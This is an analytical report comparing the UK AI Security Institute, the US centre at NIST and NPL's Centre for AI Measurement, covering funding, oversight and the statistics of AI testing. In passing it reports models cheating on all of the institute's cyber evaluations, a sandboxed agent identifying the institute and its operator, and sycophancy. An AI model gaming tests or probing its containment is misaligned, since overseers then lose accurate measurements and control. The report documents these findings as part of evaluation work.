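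Official annual budgets for the two bodies are hard to find, so this comparison relies on AP, which puts the American figure at about one-eighth of the British one. That implies around £60 million a year for the British institute. The gap is about to widen. In the October Budget the government promised the institute an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if ministers spread that over four years, each year's share would be about four times the American centre's whole allocation. The £500 million that Burnham's office cites also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

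The available accounts give impressions of staffing but no headcounts. AP calls the American centre tiny and mentions staff leaving. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical people into government on salaries below private-sector levels.

The difference in what the two bodies publish is easier to see because both tested the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute has also published tests of leading American models, including one of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In a separate experiment, it put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and reported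 that the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

### Which differences the host explains

The clearest effect of each institute's host is on its standards work. The American centre is housed at NIST, whose staff write measurement guidance, and its draft on uplift appeared in a NIST publication series with a normal public comment period. The British institute began working on international standards only in November 2026, at the prime minister's request.

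The host institution explains part of the funding gap between the two institutes. At NIST, the US centre competes with atomic clocks and roof repairs for funds that Congress controls, while British ministers can put money into a favoured project at the next Budget. The change of administration did not create the gap, since the centre already had no more than $10 million in 2024, under President Biden. But its small budget is also a political choice, because Congress could have given it more. By August, OpenAI was among those calling for the centre to get more money and support.

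Both governments turned their institutes towards security within a few months of each other, although the UK's was in a ministry and the US's was in a laboratory, so where the institutes were housed does not explain the change. Both governments had come to power since the institutes were founded. The change of administration in the US better explains what was distinctive in the American version, particularly the duties to resist foreign regulation and secure US dominance in standards.

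Another host would not have protected Britain's access to models either. The White House singled out the companies because they were American, and it could have made the same request if the institute had been at NPL. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations two days before the dispute became public, so his closeness to the institute may have helped reverse the decision, but there is no evidence that it did.

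The cause of the halt in publication is less clear. NIST had long published results that companies disliked, as it did with face recognition in 2019, but this tradition apparently did not protect the centre's reports. This suggests that housing a body in a measurement laboratory is not enough to make it independent.

### Closeness to the executive

Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which has lobbied for NIST's AI funding, told AP that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others told AP that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

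Events in Britain give the hopeful view some support. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon he had quoted them to Parliament and announced a Cabinet committee. The extra £120 million came three months after the move to the Cabinet Office, but it is weaker evidence because the institute had been well funded inside DSIT and a summer of AI security incidents had alarmed many governments. Ball gives the older example of the Government Digital Service, which modernised public services online from 2011 and succeeded early on partly because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate. The AI institute mostly needs cooperation from companies, which the Cabinet Office cannot compel in the same way.

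Closeness to government has a drawback in Britain too. Burnham used the letter to launch a diplomatic campaign, and spoke of the world "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The directors had been more careful, and had twice stressed how uncertain they were. The government published the letter, so anyone can compare it with what Burnham said. Americans cannot make the same comparison for their own centre while its reports on models remain unpublished. They also know less about who is responsible for it. British ministers announced which department would be responsible for the institute, but the only public account of the American centre's new reporting line comes from two anonymous former officials.

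## NPL's AI measurement work and its relations with the UK institute

While the institute moved closer to the prime minister, NPL took on the less visible job of helping British companies test AI products and show buyers how far they can trust the results. The institute also tests AI, and the two bodies shared a parent ministry until July 2026, but there is little public evidence that they work together.

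### From the assurance roadmap to a new centre

NPL's new role came out of a government plan to improve the market for AI assurance. According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies worked in that market in Britain and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Buyers had little way to tell good services from bad. Some certificates in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. DSIT also cited a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

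DSIT considered certifying practitioners, certifying their processes, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with practitioners because technical standards were still immature, and it feared that certifying a process would suggest experts agreed on best practice when they did not. Someone first had to find out which tests were reliable, which is the kind of work a measurement laboratory does.

The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. DSIT said the institute's research did not already meet this need, because the institute dealt with security risks and developers' own evaluations, "as opposed to assurance across the entire AI value chain", which also includes the banks, hospitals and other organisations that use the models.

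On 29 January 2026 the government announced that NPL would lead a Centre for AI Measurement, with £10.5 million of public money. This money comes from the £11 million fund. NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the fund. On those figures, the centre takes about 95% of the fund and leaves £500,000 for everything else. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives £10.5 million as the value before VAT. With VAT it comes to £12.6 million, more than the whole fund, so the £11 million presumably excludes VAT.

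DSIT awarded the contract to NPL without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier. Most of the fund, which companies had expected to apply to, went to this single contract. It is unclear whether the spring round opened, but the centre may pass some of its money to other organisations, since NPL has mentioned future funding opportunities for them.

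The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and is worth about £2.6 million a year, a little over 1% of NPL's revenue and less than a twentieth of what the institute appears to spend. The targets are also modest, such as at least three research outputs a year. NPL is to research good practice and performance measures for AI, help companies check new assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector and with foreign partners. The research is supposed to concentrate on highly capable systems, which is where it comes closest to the institute's own work.

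NPL's call for evidence, which closed on 9 October, asked developers, buyers, regulators and others what they could not test, what prevented them and where public support would help. The answers would help decide which testing problems the centre took on first, according to Crick. When the centre launched in Teddington on 10 November, its stated priorities were still broad. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists the science of testing, support for companies trying out methods in real settings, and better coordination. It names speakers from industry, research and government but no formal partners.

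Two talks on the programme were about "AI measurement protocols", presumably step-by-step procedures for running a test. The centre does not appear to have published any yet. James Adams, who was to give one of the talks, works on testing police face recognition systems and reporting how their performance varies between demographic groups, much as NIST did in 2019. A protocol for such tests would have to specify the photographs, the groups and the error rates to report.

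NPL's publications so far are more general. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a two-day meeting on AI metrics that NPL held in October 2025. An article of the same name by Stacie Hoffmann, who now heads the centre, sets out five principles from the report. For instance, testers should judge a system by its purpose and by the consequences if it fails, measure real-world effects as well as the model, and continue testing after a customer has adopted the system. The principles are sensible, but two laboratories could follow them and still get different results for the same product.

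NPL's more detailed work is in narrower fields. It takes part in European projects on AI for detecting disease in medical images, assessing heart health from wearable sensors, and counting pollen and fungal spores. The AI in these projects does part of the measuring, so NPL can treat it much like any other instrument.

The laboratory's sponsor has almost certainly changed as well. DSIT (2026) listed NPL among its public corporations before the ministry was broken up. NPL's new sponsor is most likely the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which took over the science and innovation portfolio, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026). Catherine Page, one of that department's deputy directors, was to give the government keynote at the centre's launch. No public statement seems to name NPL among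 the bodies that moved, so the change of sponsor is an inference. If it is right, NPL and the institute have had different parent departments since July.

### What metrology adds to a test score

If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error (the uncertainty from sampling alone) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way.

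A rival model scores 83% on a separate sample of 500 questions. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the rival's three-point lead therefore runs from roughly −2 to +8, with zero well inside it, so the rival is not clearly better. Each model would have to answer about 1,300 questions for the interval around a three-point lead to just exclude zero.

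A better design can do the same with fewer questions. Suppose both models answer the same 500 questions, and only the rival is right on 30 of them and only the first model on 15. The rival's lead is still three points, but neither model can benefit from drawing an easier sample. The standard error of the difference falls to about 1.3 points, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6. On this evidence, the rival is probably better at questions of this kind.

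These calculations cover only sampling error. Metrologists draw up an uncertainty budget, which lists every known source of uncertainty and estimates its size. Suppose a tester repeats the 80% test with several equally reasonable wordings of the instructions, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining this with the sampling error gives √(1.8² + 2²), or 2.7 points. The interval widens from 3.5 points either way to 5.3, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would be too confident in the score.

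The AI Security Institute has found several sources of uncertainty in its own tests that are harder to quantify. The phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. Raising the cap on an AI agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a scoring program counts cheating as success, adding more questions makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error.

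The interval also does not show whether the questions resemble real use. A model may do well on medical exam questions and badly on hurried notes from a real clinic. After the test, the developer may also update an online model overnight without changing its name, whereas a grocer's test weight stays nearly the same between calibrations.

The institute has developed its own methods for dealing with such problems. It has built HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations whose results fall into groups, such as many attempts at each of several tasks. In 2026 it released optstop, a tool that continues a test only where the estimate is not yet precise enough. It also has a method for checking the reliability of AI models that grade other models' answers.

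The institute therefore has little need for NPL's help with statistics. NPL could add more by helping different testers get comparable results. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* proposes that the laboratory supply standard datasets and ways of assessing data quality. Metrology institutes have also long compared measurements between laboratories, and assurance firms could similarly test the same model separately and investigate why their scores differ.

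### Documented links between NPL and the institute

Searches of the two bodies' websites found no memorandum of understanding, joint paper, secondment, shared committee or joint standards project. The clearest contact between them is the November launch, whose programme listed Oliver Jones, the institute's deputy director for strategy and international work, as a panellist in a discussion of the measurement science behind AI assurance.

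Two other accounts suggest a closer connection. Horton's *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement in government-backed AI assurance* (2026) reported that the centre would bring together the institute, DSIT, regulators, companies and international partners. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) goes further, saying that NPL and the institute "anchor the innovation and measurement work" under the roadmap. techUK is a trade association with its own part in that programme, so it should know how the work is organised. But NPL is the contract's only supplier, and its announcement of the centre does not mention the institute.

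Shared funding is weak evidence of a tie between the two bodies. DSIT paid for both, and the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says that the fund will work alongside the institute's efforts on security risks, but two programmes can do that without their staff ever meeting. The centre's known staff connections are with other organisations. Hoffmann used to run digital standards at DSIT, and Adams and Ana Alania, who manages NPL's AI programme, both came from the Alan Turing Institute.

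The institute publicises its partnerships on its blog. Between December 2025 and June 2026 it announced several, including ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the German government. But no title or summary on the blog up to late October mentions NPL. The agreement with Australia is an example of a formal tie. The two countries' institutes are to share information on AI capabilities and risks and on the best ways to test systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

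NPL scientists may still advise the institute informally, and some of the institute's work is secret. The distance between the two also has an innocent explanation, since neither has needed the other for its daily work. The institute mostly studies a few very capable models from a few developers, while NPL mostly helps companies that make or buy products.

### The same work under one roof at NIST

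In the US, NIST does both kinds of work. It houses the US centre and the Information Technology Laboratory, which does research on computing and its measurement.

This arrangement should make programmes like NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley reported in July 2026, easier. Its use of private test data matters because developers train models on public text that may include published test questions and answers. A model can then score well by recalling the answers, and a narrow error bar would not reveal this.

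Such a programme needs people who can design a fair test, data that has not been leaked, and developers willing to take part. NIST has decades of experience with the first two, and the US centre has agreements with the leading companies. It is unclear how much the centre contributed to the new evaluation. Having a common parent does not guarantee that NIST staff and the centre will cooperate, but it lets them do so without an agreement between departments. In Britain, NPL has experience with data quality and the institute has access to models, so a joint programme would probably need the approval of two departments.

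### Measurement in the international network

The institute also represents Britain in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose name suggests NPL's field of measurement. Governments set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists nine countries and the European Union as members and quotes the institute's interim director, but does not mention NPL.

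Some metrology institutes do take part. NIST, the US measurement laboratory, is involved through the US centre, which belongs to it. French metrologists probably contribute too, because France's national institute for AI evaluation brings together several public bodies, including the metrology laboratory LNE. The new name therefore describes the subject of the work rather than the kind of organisation that does it.

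Metrologists also have their own international bodies, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, where Paul Duncan of NPL co-chairs a group on data quality. Either these bodies or the national AI institutes could produce an agreed method for stating the uncertainty of an AI test. Britain has a leading position in both groups, through NPL and the UK institute, but the two organisations have little visible contact.

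### Who should anchor the assurance market

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that the institute should be the anchor of Britain's AI assurance market, which DSIT's roadmap had forecast could be worth £18.8 billion a year by 2035. The White House had just shown how easily the institute could lose early access to American models, and they wanted it to be useful in ways that did not depend on that access.

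They propose two main steps. The first is steady government support for Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, which independent testers and several other national institutes already use. With that support, Inspect could become the industry's standard tool and save new firms the cost of building their own. The second is for the institute to help the government write requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, where buyers may insist on a British supplier. UKAS would then certify the firms that met the requirements.

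This is a good case for using the institute's expertise. Its staff have tested more of the most capable models than almost anyone else in government, and its budget is much larger than the centre's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that no other public body is better placed, though they admit that ministers would have to widen its remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

That conclusion gives too little weight to NPL, which already has a four-year contract for much of this work. Inspect makes a test easier to run and repeat, but two firms can use it with different questions and scoring rules and reach opposite verdicts on the same product. UKAS needs an agreed method to assess firms against, and DSIT put off accreditation in 2025 because none existed. The institute also relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, which is awkward for a body that would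 help to decide who is fit to judge those developers. NPL does not depend on developers in this way, and it already works with hospitals and manufacturers, whose needs go well beyond security.

NPL has weaknesses and admits several of them. It says that scientific thoroughness can make it slow in a fast-moving field, that most metrology institutes lack expertise in AI's social effects, and that they should not try to compete with big technology companies. It also expects other organisations to carry out ongoing checks on whether AI products conform to standards. £2.6 million a year will not pay for much testing of the most expensive models.

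For most buyers, NPL is still the better body to rely on. A hospital comparing two programs for reading X-rays needs representative images, a fair comparison and a realistic error bar, and the institute's skill in simulating cyberattacks would help little. An electricity network about to give an AI agent control of its computers has more reason to want the institute's advice. Some firms will serve both kinds of customer, and they would benefit if NPL checked the test methods in Inspect and the institute told NPL how the newest models defeat those methods.
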